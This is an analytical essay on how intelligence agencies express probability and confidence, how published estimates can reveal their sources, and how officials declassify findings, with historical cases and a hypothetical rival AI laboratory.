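In 2007, however, CIA director Michael Hayden said something very close to the supposedly nonsensical version when he told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could offer this only with low confidence. Analysts were virtually certain that the reactor, which Syria was building at al-Kibar, had a military purpose, but they could not find the other parts of a weapons programme, such as a plant for extracting the plutonium. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) retells the episode from Hayden's memoir.

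His statement makes sense if the certainty came from general knowledge of what such reactors are for, and confidence measured the direct evidence. It is a contradiction if confidence means how sure the analyst feels. The agencies had not agreed how to define the term. Bush decided not to bomb the site, partly because his policy required an imminent threat and low confidence made one hard to claim.

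### What could change the estimate?

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist at Harvard, argued in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might shift the probability. This helps a decision-maker judge whether to wait.

Suppose an agency suspects that a rival laboratory has an internal model able to automate much of AI research, and puts the probability at 60 per cent. In one case, the agency expects a report from a second informant, which could move the estimate to anywhere from 30 to 85 per cent. In another, it has nearly exhausted its sources, and the next report could move the estimate only to between 55 and 65 per cent.

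Suppose the government can pay 50 units for an emergency programme to protect its own networks and laboratories, and the programme would prevent a loss of 100 if the rival has the model. With a 60 per cent chance that the rival has it, doing nothing costs 60 on average. If the government must choose today, it should pay for the programme in both versions, and the difference between the two estimates does not matter.

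The difference matters once the government can wait for the report. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the report moves the estimate to one end of its range or the other. In the first version, the chance of ending at 85 per cent must be 6 in 11 and the chance of ending at 30 per cent must be 5 in 11, because the possible results have to average out to today's 60. (If they didn't, the agency ought to have changed its estimate already.) At 85 per cent the government pays 50 for the programme. At 30 per cent it does nothing and faces an average loss of 30. Its average cost is therefore:

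(6/11 × 50) + (5/11 × 30) ≈ 41

Waiting is about 9 units better than acting today, so the government should wait unless the delay would lose more than 9 units. In the second version, the programme is worth buying at both 55 and 65 per cent, so the report can't change the decision and waiting gains nothing.

How much this matters depends on the programme's cost. If it cost only 20 units, the government should buy it even at a probability of 30 per cent, and would have no reason to wait in either version. But an official who hears only "60 per cent, moderate confidence" doesn't know which version she is in, so she can't work any of this out.

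The search for Osama bin Laden followed roughly this logic. When analysts first told President Obama in autumn 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked them to look for more evidence. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to get it, and the people in the compound might leave or discover that someone was watching. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue that the main change was in how much more the agencies could hope to learn. At al-Kibar, by contrast, analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush had time to keep studying it.

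If confidence means how little an estimate would change with new information, it may be high because the evidence is excellent or because nobody can get any more. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030. Any answer is largely speculation, yet further study would hardly change it, so by this measure it could deserve high confidence. A reader who took high confidence to mean good evidence would be misled. Their 2017 paper therefore separates three things that "confidence" can mean: the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable analysts might hold, and how far new information could move the judgement.

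They then tested whether officials notice the distinction. In 2016 they gave 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College three invented decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They varied the probability by 15 percentage points and separately varied each of the three kinds of confidence. All four affected the officials' answers. Support for delay averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale when analysts in the scenario disagreed little and expected no change in their view. It rose to 5.2 when the analysts thought more investigation could change their view substantially. In a second study, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each one on the three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time.

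People can evidently use the distinction when someone explains it. But the explanation in the scenarios was a single clear paragraph, and the authors knew of no real case where officials had discussed all three together.

### Do readers recover the intended number?

Kent's story involves one phrase and a few colleagues, but psychologists have since tested many more readers. They often use climate reports, because climate scientists also attach official probability ranges to ordinary words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) treats the two fields as sharing a problem and suggests that the language of uncertainty can itself cause confusion.

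*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, reports a study of readers in 24 countries. The readers saw sentences from the reports of the United Nations' climate panel and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. Their answers were closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the words.

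*Verbal Probabilities* (2019) reports an online experiment on Directive 203 with 924 people. Some saw the official range in brackets after each probability term. Others could click to open the full table or hover over the term to see its range, and a control group saw only the term. With the range in brackets, readers' interpretations matched the directive 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent in the control group. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. This suggests that explanatory pages like the one in national estimates are of limited use, since a glossary helps only readers who look at it.

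Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and a combination of the two with 1,202 participants. Senders and receivers agreed more closely with numbers than with words, and adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

These experiments measured whether people recover the number a writer had in mind, not whether they then make better decisions, and most participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Still, all three support the same conclusion, and they are relevant to how the press reworded "probably plans" in 2025. "Likely planned" was harmless, because the directive treats "likely" and "probably" as equal, but "most likely planned" isn't on the scale, and readers could easily take it to mean "very likely", a band that starts at 80 per cent. An editor would have been much more reluctant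 to change a printed "55 to 80 per cent".

### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

In the mid-1970s, U.S. Defense Department officials complained that intelligence reports gave them no way to tell how reliable the conclusions were. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) responded in January 1976 by starting a trial in which its reports expressed uncertainty in numbers. Marchio reconstructs the trial from declassified files. Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, his analysts could too.

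In a trial, analysts marked judgements in selected reports with a percentage to show how probable each judgement was, and a letter, A, B or C, to show their confidence in the source material. This kept likelihood and confidence apart decades before Directive 203 required it. Afterwards the agency asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 answered. Most of them liked the percentages, which they said increased their trust in the agency's judgement, but they had little enthusiasm for the letters. From July 1976 the agency put percentages on all the major judgements in one of its main series of reports, and dropped the letters.

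This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 17 per cent of the readers replied, and those who liked the change may have been more likely to reply. The survey asked whether readers found the percentages useful, but did not check whether readers understood them or whether the percentages were accurate. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a study published in 1977 mentioned the trial as an example to follow.

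The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for another two years. Marchio found no document explaining why it ended. Wilson and other officials who had pushed for it had left, and the agencies were busy with congressional investigations and budget cuts. There were also problems with the numbers. One analyst who wrote such reports recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that the agency did not consistently check whether its judgements had come true.

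### False precision

Several analysts in the trial worried that percentages would suggest a precision that neither the data nor an analyst's "hunch" could justify. This is still the main objection to numbers. "Seventy per cent" looks like a measurement, so readers may give it too much weight when it is one person's impression of two scraps of evidence.

The usual example is the bin Laden case. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that Obama heard estimates ranging from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, and he found the discussion confusing. The economist John Kay sides with him. Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* quotes Obama's later complaint that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". In Kay's view, Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and the percentages did not tell him.

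Friedman and Zeckhauser draw a different lesson from the same meetings. They argue that Obama's advisers should have combined their views before presenting them, because a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single figure without losing anything that matters to the choice. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman recommended giving the president one likelihood, weighted towards the more credible estimates, and then a separate statement of confidence. He thought that by calling the matter a coin flip, Obama had in effect given most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. John Kay disputes that Obama reached such a conclusion.

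The single figure is enough for a decision that has to be made at once, as in the 60 per cent case above, but it doesn't show why people disagreed, which can be worth knowing. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at 60 per cent, while the head of the bin Laden team put it at 95. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell said the counterterrorism officers were drawing on recent successes, whereas he remembered how circumstantial evidence had misled the agencies about Iraq's weapons. According to Morell's memoir, this exchange was important in shaping the president's choice. The numbers were useful because Obama could see from them that the two disagreed, which he could not have done if both had said "probably".

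Putting a judgement in vague words doesn't make it any less of a hunch. An analyst who writes "likely" has still chosen a range of probabilities, and the reader will supply a number anyway. Where a single figure would claim too much, the analyst can give a range, like those Directive 203 already assigns to its terms. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council made what I think is a better argument for numbers, which is that without them nobody can check over time whether the analysts are any good.

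After the failure over Iraq, intelligence organisations adopted formal rules for expressing probability, and virtually all of them chose standard words rather than numbers, according to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021). *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in the second of two experiments that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. For example, "There is a real chance they have it" implies more strongly than "30 per cent" that somebody should act. Since Directive 203 forbids analysts to argue for a policy, numbers seem to suit it better.

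### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may also fear that admitting uncertainty will lower the public's trust in their agency. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), with 5,780 participants across five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

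Those were published figures on familiar subjects. Readers may react differently to a spy agency's claim about a hostile country's secret laboratory, since they cannot look up the data and many will already have an opinion of the agency. The result still weakens the argument that uncertainty should be hidden because the public can't cope with it.

Using a number or a word can also affect a forecaster's credibility once the outcome is known. Collins and Mandel found that when an event given a low probability happened, forecasters kept more credibility if they had used a number. When it did not happen, they had more credibility if they had used a word. For high-probability forecasts, the choice made no difference. These experiments therefore don't consistently favor either format for an agency concerned only with its reputation.

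### How accurate are the estimates?

Even if readers understood "90 per cent" perfectly, they would still need to know whether things that officials call 90 per cent probable happen nine times in ten. Statisticians call this calibration, and it can only be judged over many estimates.

The largest test so far found that military officers and civilian officials were overconfident in their judgements. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 estimates of the chance that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. The estimates came from 1,894 officers and officials at four military colleges, who represented more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated at 90 per cent were true 57 or 58 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). When they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than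 a quarter of cases. About two-thirds would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

Using words didn't help the officials judge more accurately. When they chose from the American agencies' list of terms in one part of the study, statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time, while statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 per cent of the time. The officials seemed more prone to believe false claims than to doubt true ones. Friedman confirmed this by asking some of them for the probability of a claim and others for the probability of its opposite. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but came to 110. An agency that asks its analysts only whether a rival has a certain model may get a higher probability than one that also asks what else could explain the evidence.

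These were quick answers to a survey, whereas a national estimate goes through weeks of argument. Finished intelligence work has scored better, though the results are mixed. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and, as Friedman summarises it, found them underconfident, meaning that events the analysts called probable happened more often than their figures implied. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 American forecasts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Some of the gap between these results and the survey may be due to review by colleagues, and some to analysts knowing more about their own region than officers know about the subjects of a general quiz.

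Nicholas Miller's study is the closest to the problem of rival AI, because it covers judgements about which countries were secretly trying to acquire a dangerous technology. He scored 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation from US national estimates. The early ones were quite overconfident and the later ones were better, which suggests that agencies can improve over decades if they have a record to learn from.

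Brief training may reduce overconfidence. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials read an explanation, which took about two minutes, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their estimates were significantly better than those of officials who hadn't read it, almost entirely because they had become more cautious. He tested them only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

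American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their own accuracy, for fear that it would expose analysts to too much criticism. Outsiders can't measure the agencies' accuracy on Chinese AI, because the agencies' public claims about its capabilities are too vague to score.

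## How can a published estimate give away its source?

The agencies' vagueness about Chinese AI makes their accuracy hard to check, but it also protects their sources. A rival's security staff will read a published estimate and ask who could have known each thing in it, and a more precise estimate leaves them with fewer suspects.

### What security staff look for

The most obvious clue is a detail that few people knew. In the invented case, an accurate description of the internal model would already point to the thirty or so people who know what it does. If the minister adds that the model still fails at one kind of experiment, and only the six people who ran that experiment know this, the laboratory will look at those six. Its computer records may also show who else opened the results.

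The timing of an estimate can also narrow the search for its source. If a minister states the estimate three days after an internal demonstration at a rival laboratory, the laboratory will suspect someone who was in the room. It will also look for a fast means of communication, since an informant who could report only on trips abroad would have taken longer.

An exact number or phrase may exist in only one document. Suppose a laboratory's managers received a summary saying that its model completes "about 70 per cent" of its test tasks, while the engineers' table gives the figure as 71. If an official abroad says 71, the source has probably seen the table. A laboratory that suspects a leak can also give each team a slightly different figure and wait to see which one appears in public.

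Facts that are harmless separately can expose a source when someone combines them. For example, one official might mention that the agency has known about a laboratory's model since the spring. Months later another official, perhaps unaware of the first remark, says that nobody knows how the laboratory trained it. The laboratory can then look for someone who had joined the project by spring and works on testing but not on training.

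The stated confidence is also a clue. When an agency is highly confident about an internal model that no outsider can test, a rival will assume that the agency has good information, because the other explanation, that the question is easy to settle, hardly applies. If the agency's confidence rises from low to high between two reports, the rival also learns roughly when the better information arrived.

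### How far one statement can raise suspicion

A simple calculation shows how much precision matters. The figures are invented. Suppose the laboratory's head of security thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agency has an informant inside. The minister then describes the model precisely. He judges that the chance of hearing such a statement was 60 per cent if there is an informant and 5 per cent if there isn't, since the agency might have guessed well or intercepted a message. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, his suspicion becomes:

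(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.060 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

Now suppose the minister says only that the laboratory is making rapid progress. He might easily have heard that without an informant, so he puts the two chances at 60 and 40 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.060 / 0.420 ≈ 14%

An agency with an informant is as likely to make the precise statement as the vague one, but an agency without an informant is much less likely to make the precise one. The precise statement is therefore twelve times as likely with an informant as without, and the vague one only one and a half times as likely.

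Vague statements can still raise suspicion when combined. Six independent statements, each with the same ratio, would raise it from 10 to about 56 per cent, nearly as far as the one precise statement. Six officials repeating the same approved sentence would raise it much less, because the laboratory learns almost nothing new after the first one.

A laboratory that sees a 57 per cent chance that there is an informant still can't tell who it is. If suspicion is divided equally, the chance is about 2 per cent for each of thirty people but nearly 10 per cent for each of six, and a laboratory could watch six people closely.

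### Explaining confidence means describing the source

Under good analytic practice, including Directive 203, an agency should explain the basis for its confidence. In the invented case, the agency would have to disclose that its judgement depends on one unconfirmed report from inside the laboratory, which is enough for the laboratory's head of security to start an investigation.

In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), Mark Chinen, a law professor at Seattle University, considers what a conscientious decision-maker would ask on hearing that an agency has "moderate confidence". She would ask whether the agencies disagree and why, which might lead to a discussion of a particular source that one agency trusts and another does not. Chinen thinks she is entitled to that discussion. In his view, an agency cannot excuse its errors by calling its judgements informed opinion and also stop others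 from examining the facts behind them. This is a good argument for telling legislators in a closed session, but a weaker one for publication, because the rival would read the answer too.

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, political scientists writing for Good Authority, describe the same conflict in diplomacy. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without giving details, and Moscow dismissed the charge as groundless. That same week, the American military released evidence against Iran, a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from a tanker. Even some allies doubted it, because the video was ambiguous and no other evidence supported the American account. A government can therefore reveal something about how it collects intelligence and still fail to persuade others.

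### The Soviet telegrams of 1927

The best-documented loss of a source began on 12 May 1927, when British police raided the London building that housed the Soviet trade delegation and Arcos, a Soviet trading company. They were looking for a missing military document and did not find it. Twelve days later the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons that his government intended to break off relations with Moscow.

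Baldwin needed better evidence than the raid had produced, so he used Soviet telegrams. According to Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates, he read out or paraphrased five of them, with their dates and senders. The Soviet chargé d'affaires in London had sent four to Moscow, and Moscow had sent the fifth to its representative in Peking. Baldwin used them to argue that Soviet diplomats had lied about their agent in China and had organised propaganda in Britain. He said the case did "not depend upon inference".

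Moscow could compare every quotation with its own copy. Baldwin remarked at one point that "there is one word missing". A stolen paper copy is normally complete, whereas codebreakers often have to leave gaps, so the remark suggested that Britain had broken a Soviet cipher. A recent Chinese police raid on the Soviet embassy in Peking might have explained how Britain obtained the telegram sent there, but it couldn't explain the four from London.

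The questions that followed were fair, since members were to debate the break with Moscow two days later and wanted to see the evidence, but they made the exposure worse. David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, asked Baldwin to print the documents in full, "including the headings". Baldwin called this a very reasonable request. The government's official collection included both papers found in the raid and telegrams intercepted by the Foreign Office, according to the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*. In another exchange, recorded in Hansard's *Russian documents command paper 2874*, a member teased the home secretary, William Joynson-Hicks, that his department seemed to need nobody's help. "I admit that our information is pretty good," he replied. Moscow probably learned little from the remark by then, but Joynson-Hicks had publicly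 expressed high confidence in the information.

In August 1920 the prime minister, Lloyd George, let newspapers publish some decrypted Soviet messages to embarrass Moscow. The codebreakers at the Government Code and Cypher School later sent the cabinet new decrypts with a note warning that intelligence used for publicity "will be lost to us". Ministers still used the telegrams in 1927, and Bokša, in *The evolution of the British secret service*, thinks they did so partly to cover their embarrassment over the raid. The school's head, Alastair Denniston, wrote bitterly that ministers had found it necessary to compromise his work "beyond question".

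Moscow then adopted the one-time pad for its diplomatic messages. The sender encrypts each message with a page of random numbers that only the receiver also has, and nobody can break the encryption if each page is used only once. Bokša, relying on the historian Christopher Andrew, writes that the British read hardly any high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the next twenty years. The public argument also remained unsettled, as the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Arkady Rosengolz, denied that he or his staff had sent or received any such telegrams, according to a press report preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

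### Where the usual version fails

Britain lost its access to Soviet messages more gradually than people often say. John Tiltman, a British codebreaker in India, worked on messages between Moscow, Kabul and Tashkent. In *Experiences 1920-1939*, he recalls that his section went on recovering Soviet code books until the summer of 1928, a year after Baldwin's speech. One-time pads appeared on those links during 1928, and after that the section could read almost nothing.

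Despite the loss, the British continued to read some messages of the Communist International, the Moscow-run organisation of foreign communist parties. Benson, in an account of later American work on Soviet ciphers, notes that Britain has released thousands of the organisation's secret messages from 1934 to 1937.

It is also hard to show that a disclosure caused a change of cipher. Tiltman describes at least three new Soviet systems between late 1921 and the spring of 1922, when no British minister was reading telegrams aloud. If Moscow changed its ciphers that often, a new one after a disclosure is weak evidence that the disclosure caused it. The one-time pad is better evidence, because it was a far more laborious system rather than another variation on the old ones. But the evidence for a link is still mostly that the pad came after the disclosure.

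The earlier losses were smaller, and Bokša overstates one of them. After the 1920 disclosure, Soviet radio messages disappeared for some months and returned in a stronger cipher, which the British broke within weeks. In 1923 the government quoted more decrypts in a protest to Moscow. Bokša writes that the school then needed several months to identify the next cipher, but the source cited, Tiltman's memoir, describes a delay in India. The London section had already solved a similar system and hadn't told its colleagues there. So part of the damage blamed on ministers came from poor communication among the codebreakers. Because the first two disclosures did fairly little damage, ministers may have been more willing to risk a third.

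### Damage that comes late, or not at all

In March 1927, two months before Baldwin's speech, Germany obtained hundreds of its own First World War messages that Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section, had decrypted. They came out in a legal dispute, not in an estimate, but the consequences are relevant. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), captured German documents show that an urgent effort to improve military and diplomatic ciphers began a few weeks later, including work on a stronger version of the Enigma cipher machine. The improvements did not appear in German messages until years later.

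The German navy had already adopted a form of Enigma in 1926, so the disclosure can't have started the move to machines, though it may have hastened it. Because the effect of a disclosure can be delayed, an agency that is still receiving intercepts a month later can't conclude that the disclosure was harmless.

President Kennedy openly accepted some loss of secrecy in October 1962, when he released U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Carnegie and Carson write that, according to memos since declassified, releasing them considerably damaged sources and methods. But the photographs were conclusive, unlike the Russian accusation and the Iranian video in 2019.

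Sometimes a rival misses the clue. After the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Chicago Tribune published material derived from decoded Japanese messages, but Chinen writes that the Japanese military never realised that the Americans had broken its wartime codes. A disclosure does harm only if the enemy notices the evidence and believes it, though no agency could have counted on Japan's failure to do so.

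### Do agencies invoke "sources and methods" too often?

Chinen thinks they do. He accepts that exposure can be harmful, but objects to treating every source as equally fragile. A target can change a code, but large military movements must eventually take place in the open, where satellites can see them. A government could therefore debate some intelligence in detail. A sensible adversary also assumes that others are already intercepting its messages and trying to recruit its people. If the head of security in the calculation above had started out 90 per cent sure there was an informant, the precise statement would have raised that only to 99 per cent. It would still have helped him work out who the informant was, and Chinen concedes that his argument is stronger for broad policy than for fine detail.

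Chinen also questions the value of the secrecy, since a source matters only as much as its information affects a decision. Officials who withhold information seldom suffer the consequences when it is wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, secrecy kept the public from seeing how weak the evidence about weapons and terrorist links was, whether or not anyone intended that. He quotes Jennifer Sims, who has written on the theory of intelligence, as saying that analysts tend to favour more highly classified information, although a sensitive collection method doesn't guarantee a good result.

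Keeley defends the agencies, arguing that they use secrecy to keep information from foreign services, not to hide corruption or incompetence. He says they withhold sources even from most of their own staff. He adds that exposure also harms the public, because a government with less information may choose worse policies.

This is a fair account of why the rule exists, but it doesn't show that officials always apply it honestly. Keeley says the damage from leaks has been demonstrated within the intelligence services, where outsiders can't examine it, and he admits that leaks occasionally reveal incompetence. In 1927, ministers in an embarrassing position gave away a good source that their own codebreakers wanted to keep, which suggests that political convenience can lead officials to disclose secrets as well as hide them.

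### What is different about AI

A published detail about an internal AI model may leave few possible sources, because only a few dozen people may know how the model performs. A missile programme needs factories, test ranges and thousands of workers, so a detail about a missile may leave many more. Information about an AI model also goes out of date quickly, but publishing it can still expose the informant. The person who reported on last year's model may still work at the laboratory, even if an official thinks the model is safe to describe because everyone now has a better one.

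On the other hand, AI researchers change employers, publish papers and gossip, so an agency could often learn something without an informant. If that raised the chance of a precise statement without an informant from 5 to 20 per cent, the head of security's suspicion would rise to 25 per cent instead of 57. A laboratory that stops its staff from publishing and talking to outsiders removes these other possible sources, which makes its informants easier to find.

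Companies are a different kind of source. The American agencies' account of MiniMax's attempts to trick Claude Code, for instance, probably came from Anthropic's own records. So few American companies sell leading models that calling one of them "a US developer" would hide little. Anthropic isn't at risk of arrest in China, but a Chinese company that learns which of its accounts attracted attention can open new ones and change its behavior.

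Readers also have more reason to want a company's name than an informant's. The American developers compete with the Chinese firms they report on, and they gain if Washington treats those firms as thieves. Their records may still be accurate, but if an agency conceals that its evidence came from a competitor, readers can't allow for that competitor's interest in the result.

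## How do officials publish a conclusion while hiding its source?

The simplest way to protect a source is to publish the conclusion and withhold all the evidence for it. President Truman did this on 23 September 1949, when he announced that the government had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks" (Truman Library, 1949). That was the only sentence of intelligence in his statement. In the rest, he reminded Americans that the government had always expected other countries to develop the bomb, and called for international control of atomic energy.

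### What Truman left out

Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, traces the American discovery to a weather plane that picked up radioactive debris on special filters while flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September. The debris set off the 112th alert of a new detection system; natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. Six days later the Director of Central Intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, handed Truman a cautious memo that offered an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). American laboratories then analysed the debris, and British planes and the US Navy's rainwater collectors found more of it. By the time Truman spoke, the Air Force office in charge had concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium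 bomb between 27 and 30 August.

Truman said "within recent weeks" instead of giving that four-day range, and he did not mention planes, debris or plutonium. But any announcement would have revealed that the United States could detect a test. Burr thinks Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they hadn't known that it had a detection system. They later learned from spies at the British Embassy how the Americans had detected the test. This probably did limited damage, because the Soviets could have stopped an informant much more easily than they could keep the wind from carrying debris from a bomb exploded in the open air.

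*RUSSIANS HAVE BOMB*, a press report from the time on Papers Past, says correspondents took Truman's statement to mean that Russia had the bomb. Truman had two advantages that a minister speaking about a rival's AI may lack. He was admitting that America had lost its monopoly, which he had little reason to invent. The British and Canadian governments also made the announcement at the same time, and Britain had collected its own samples, so its support added much more than that of an ally that had only read the American report.

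The White House wanted to speak about the test before Moscow could boast about it, and did so. In response, the Soviet government did not admit to testing a weapon and tried to suggest that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

### Showing a source the rival already knows

When a conclusion alone won't persuade anyone, officials can sometimes show evidence from one source while hiding another. In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, displayed U-2 photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The United States and Britain were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence whose role became public only later. Harrington (2022) notes in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* that the Soviets already knew about the U-2 and what it could do, which probably made the photographs easier to release.

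Soviet security officers arrested Penkovsky three days before Stevenson presented the photographs, so the photographs didn't expose him. The Soviet authorities executed him about six months later.

The photographs helped win support for the American naval blockade because they proved the claim without Penkovsky's help. The agency in the invented case has nothing comparable to show, since the data centre's electricity use can't prove what the model does.

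Officials can also publish less detail than the source recorded. The United States has published satellite images of Iranian nuclear sites after removing sensitive detail. In 2019 President Trump posted a much sharper picture of a damaged Iranian missile site, reportedly from a secret spy satellite, which gave foreign analysts evidence of how much detail American cameras could capture.

### Writing for release

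When an agency writes a secret report, it can include a shareable section called a tearline. The tearline gives the report's substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* normally requires a tearline for reports that contain threat information and that only the originating agency can release more widely. The writer may leave out anything that would identify a source, and material that foreign governments supplied on condition that it not be shared further.

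A tearline can be shared with more people than the full report, but it isn't necessarily public, because declassification is a separate decision. National Intelligence Estimates and the President's daily briefs are exempt from the tearline requirement, so their judgements about a rival's AI may have no tearline until somebody asks for one.

For some warnings about threats inside the United States, the directive requires the tearline to indicate how credible the source is. The writer labels the source "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for that judgment and "undetermined" if it has too little information. These labels are crude, but they give a police chief some information about the evidence while revealing almost nothing to suspects about who supplied it. A similar label on claims about foreign AI would give legislators more information about the evidence than they have now.

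Readers' main protection is a rule in ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) that the sanitised version must agree with the secret one in its facts, judgements, confidence levels and probability words. An editor who removes mention of an informant cannot also change "probably" to "almost certainly". The rule applies to the intelligence agencies' own products, so it doesn't bind a president or minister who draws on them when speaking.

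The rule also limits how vague an editor can make a number. Only the engineers' table gave the rival model's test score of 71 per cent. Publishing "between 66 and 76 per cent" would hide very little, because the midpoint is 71. "More than half" is safer and true, but it would also describe a much weaker model that scored 51 per cent.

Blurring a number can also mislead readers. They usually take a range as a sign of how unsure the agency is, but here the agency knows the exact figure and is hiding it. An official can avoid the misunderstanding by saying that she has rounded the figure for security reasons, but the rival then learns that she has an exact one.

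### Who has to agree?

The agency that produced the information controls its wording. Another agency that wants a tearline sends a request to the originating agency's designated contact, explaining what the text is for and who will read it. The originating agency should answer routine requests within seven days and urgent ones, about an imminent threat, within 24 hours. The requester may suggest wording, but only the originating agency can approve it. If that agency refuses, it must give reasons. The requester can appeal to the agency's head, and agency heads can take disputes they cannot settle to the Director of National Intelligence.

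Public release involves more people. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes one case from start to finish. On 27 September 2023, an intelligence agency warned the White House that Serbia was massing troops along its border with Kosovo, three days after armed Serbs had killed a Kosovar police officer. The Europe staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president, asked to release parts of the intelligence. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, approved the attempt. The NSC's intelligence staff edited the details to obscure the sources and methods, then sent the text to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

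A team of fewer than ten people in that office handles such requests. The request form records who is asking, who will use the information, where it came from, why it should be released, the proposed public wording and the deadline. The team then agrees the wording with the agency that created the secret, and the agency can object. Difficult cases sometimes go to the head of that agency. Sullivan told Calabresi that intelligence professionals make the final decision. This was the Biden administration's practice, not a legal limit, because the president has broad authority to declassify secrets.

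The process usually took weeks, but for Serbia it took two days. On 29 September the council's spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters that Serbia had deployed advanced artillery, tanks and mechanised infantry. He did not explain how the government knew. European governments joined the United States in pressing Serbia, Britain announced more troops for Kosovo, and within days the Serbian forces were pulling back.

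It's unclear how much credit the disclosure deserves, because troops and diplomacy were also putting pressure on Serbia, and the people who told the story had run the programme. Officials had feared that Serbia might be preparing to invade, but no one outside its government knows whether it would have.

As requests for releases increased, the White House set rules for them. A release had to serve a strategic aim and come from a high-confidence assessment, because weaker assessments about Iraq had proved false. Staff learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics rather than whole reports. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024) similarly recommends that agencies publish high-confidence judgements with their important caveats and withhold the raw reporting.

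The rule of publishing only high-confidence conclusions protects the government's reputation, but it can also help a rival, who can infer from every published claim that the agencies trust their evidence. It also leaves citizens without official information about dangers for which the evidence is thin.

### Ukraine, and who disbelieved the warnings

The Serbian release grew out of a much larger effort. In mid-October 2021, senior American officials told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. William Burns, the CIA director, went to Moscow in November with a partly declassified version of their briefing and presented it to Vladimir Putin by telephone. The American team then briefed allies in more detail. The French, the Germans and others thought Russia had too much to lose by invading.

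Officials next looked for open evidence of the same facts and found commercial satellite photographs of the troop build-up that American spy satellites had detected. They gave these photographs and some details from the secret briefing to the Washington Post, which published the story on 3 December. The commercial photographs protected the spy satellites and could persuade people who distrusted the American government.

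Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, warn that if an intelligence agency's document seems to contain only public information, readers may wonder why they should take it more seriously than any other press release. The rival can also plant false information in open sources or close them off. Russia changed its rules on front-line soldiers' use of phones and social media after outside investigators used such material to show Russia's part in shooting down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine.

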